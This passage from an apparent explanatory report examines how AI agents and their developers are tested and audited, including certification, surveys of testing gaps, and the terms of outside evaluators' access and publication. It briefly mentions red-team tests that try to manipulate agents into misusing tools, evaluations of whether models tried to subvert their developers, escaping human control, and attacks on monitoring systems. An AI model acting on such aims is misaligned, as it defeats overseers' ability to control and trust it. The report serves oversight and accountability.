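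AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closer to a check of controls. It combines a policy review with technical tests that outsiders repeat at least every quarter, including attempts to manipulate the agent and make it misuse its tools. A certificate would give the retailer some evidence about a supplier's agent, but it wouldn't cover the retailer's own payment system, where the $200 limit is. The company also works on insurance for agents. If it shares the cost of failures, it has a reason to make the tests strict, though like any certifier it also wants customers to pass.

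### What surveys have found

Few organisations publish anything like a full evidence file. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 products and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers may show private records to large customers, but a small retailer may not have the bargaining power to see them.

Surveys of practitioners suggest that much of the evidence is human judgement. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and did 20 detailed case studies. Of the systems in use, 74% depended mainly on human evaluation, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Human evaluation can be very good, especially where no database holds the right answer, but an outsider can check it only if the reviewers recorded what they saw and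 how they judged it.

The earlier finding that only 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects concern security, resilience and similar qualities comes from *Tangent* (2026). Huo and colleagues cite it, and the researcher Rangeet Pan worked on both studies, so their article doesn't independently confirm the figure. According to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, *Tangent* includes interviews with ten practitioners at one organisation and a separate analysis of code repositories. Huo and colleagues also cite *Tangent* for their statement that practitioners decide for themselves when they have tested enough. That statement probably depends more on the interviews than the 7–8% figure does, so it is a weaker basis for conclusions about other companies.

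The percentage also counts tests without measuring their quality. In a project with 200 tests, that would be about 15, mostly on security. Fifteen well-chosen tests of payment limits might protect a retailer better than 100 careless ones.

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found related gaps in open-source code. It examined 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went into predictable parts such as tools and workflows. Less than 5% went into the part where the model plans its work, and about 1% of tests covered the prompts. Developers seem to test most where ordinary software tests work best. If they rarely test the prompts, a change to a prompt could alter the agent's behaviour without causing any test to fail.

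A more recent study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and Shin, 2026), gives a slightly better picture of safeguards. It reviewed 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 "stars", a sign of interest from other programmers. The projects concentrated on testing basic functions and restricting high-risk actions, but the limits didn't consistently cover every way the model could affect something. For the refund desk, this would be like enforcing the $200 limit on card refunds but not on bank transfers.

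All three code studies covered public projects. Companies may keep better tests in private, and some hobby projects have little reason to test. An auditor can use the results to decide where to look first, but not to predict what she will find at a particular company.

### Outside evaluation of AI developers

The retailer can't inspect the model it buys, so it depends partly on outside evaluators who can, some of whom work for governments. In August 2024, the US institute that later became CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, and CAISI can't block a release.

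Private evaluators gained a larger role after the incidents of 2026. In the White House accord of September 29, executives of six companies promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Antipov reports that the accord doesn't give clear instructions for carrying out these reviews.

#### The meaning of an audit

Early reviews of leading models had few of the features of an audit. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that nobody should consider METR to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. METR had worked under confidentiality agreements, had no right to share its findings with outsiders, and lacked enough access for a proper evaluation. The developers had also not formally committed to using those findings when deciding whether to release the models.

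Researchers still disagree about whether anyone can audit such companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators with access to their systems try to verify or disprove. Apollo has since agreed to test four such claims at OpenAI, including the claim that the company's models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use.

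Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She says that companies don't yet make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Good results on a developer's own benchmarks may only show that training taught the model to do well on them.

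The two positions are partly compatible, because Apollo's proposal would create the kind of claims that Cotra finds missing, though not the methods for testing them. An auditor can test the $200 limit by trying to break it, but nobody can yet test a model's intentions so directly. The evidence for a claim about intentions will therefore be weaker, even if the evaluator has full access.

#### Access and the right to publish

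Evaluators and developers disagree most about what evaluators may see and publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who say that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications on October 5, 2026. Both companies had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence a few weeks earlier. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

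Companies have good reason to guard their information, because an evaluator could take trade secrets to a competitor. Evaluators can also be attacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. But what a company regards as a trade secret may also be the evidence that a model is dangerous, so both sides can have good reasons when they disagree about disclosing the same paragraph.

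The table shows the terms of three arrangements from the autumn of 2026. The terms at Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The terms at OpenAI come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi that quotes the announcements.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | A narrow review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
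| METR, at Anthropic | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for a team of six over four months | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

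Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

METR proposed its own conditions on October 14. According to Reuters, it wants developers to allow private interviews with staff, allow assessments to be published promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because employees may know about an undocumented problem and may not mention it in front of a manager.

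A right to redact can also let a company change more of a report than its secrets. When OpenAI reviewed the report on the Hugging Face attack, it removed private information but also changed the structure, tone and emphasis, according to Antipov, who cites Reuters. The researchers said their main conclusions stayed the same, but readers can't judge the effect of such changes without seeing both versions. This is a good argument for letting evaluators control everything except narrowly defined secrets.

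Short testing periods limit what evaluators can do with their access. SecureBio agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

The size of the review team is another limit. METR has six people at Anthropic. Anthropic compares this approach to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. His criticism applies mainly to a review of the whole company. Six people could thoroughly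 test a few specific claims, as the three-week attacks on monitoring systems show, provided they report what they didn't examine.

#### Payment and independence

Developers currently choose who evaluates them, and they may also have other business with the evaluator. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, also works with the company to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation didn't mention this potential conflict.

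Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. METR goes further and accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It relies mostly on donations, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It does accept free use of the companies' models, and acknowledges that this, along with its access to unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

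METR's reliance on donations hasn't settled the argument over its independence. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR's staff include former employees of the companies it evaluates. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Some overlap is hard to avoid, because few people outside these companies have the necessary expertise. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but a company that can withdraw access still has power over the evaluator.

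A law could reduce that power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and he wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. According to NPR, no such requirement existed in early October 2026, and the EU's AI Act only recommends that large developers use outside evaluators. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and created a way to report their misconduct. A register could make auditors more accountable, but it wouldn't require companies to give them access.

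The retailer can settle many of these points in the contract with its own auditor. The retailer's board, rather than the assistant's project team, should choose the auditor and receive the report. The contract should guarantee the auditor enough time, access to the payment records and private conversations with clerks. The retailer may remove customers' personal details from the published version, but the auditor should decide the conclusions and state what she couldn't check.
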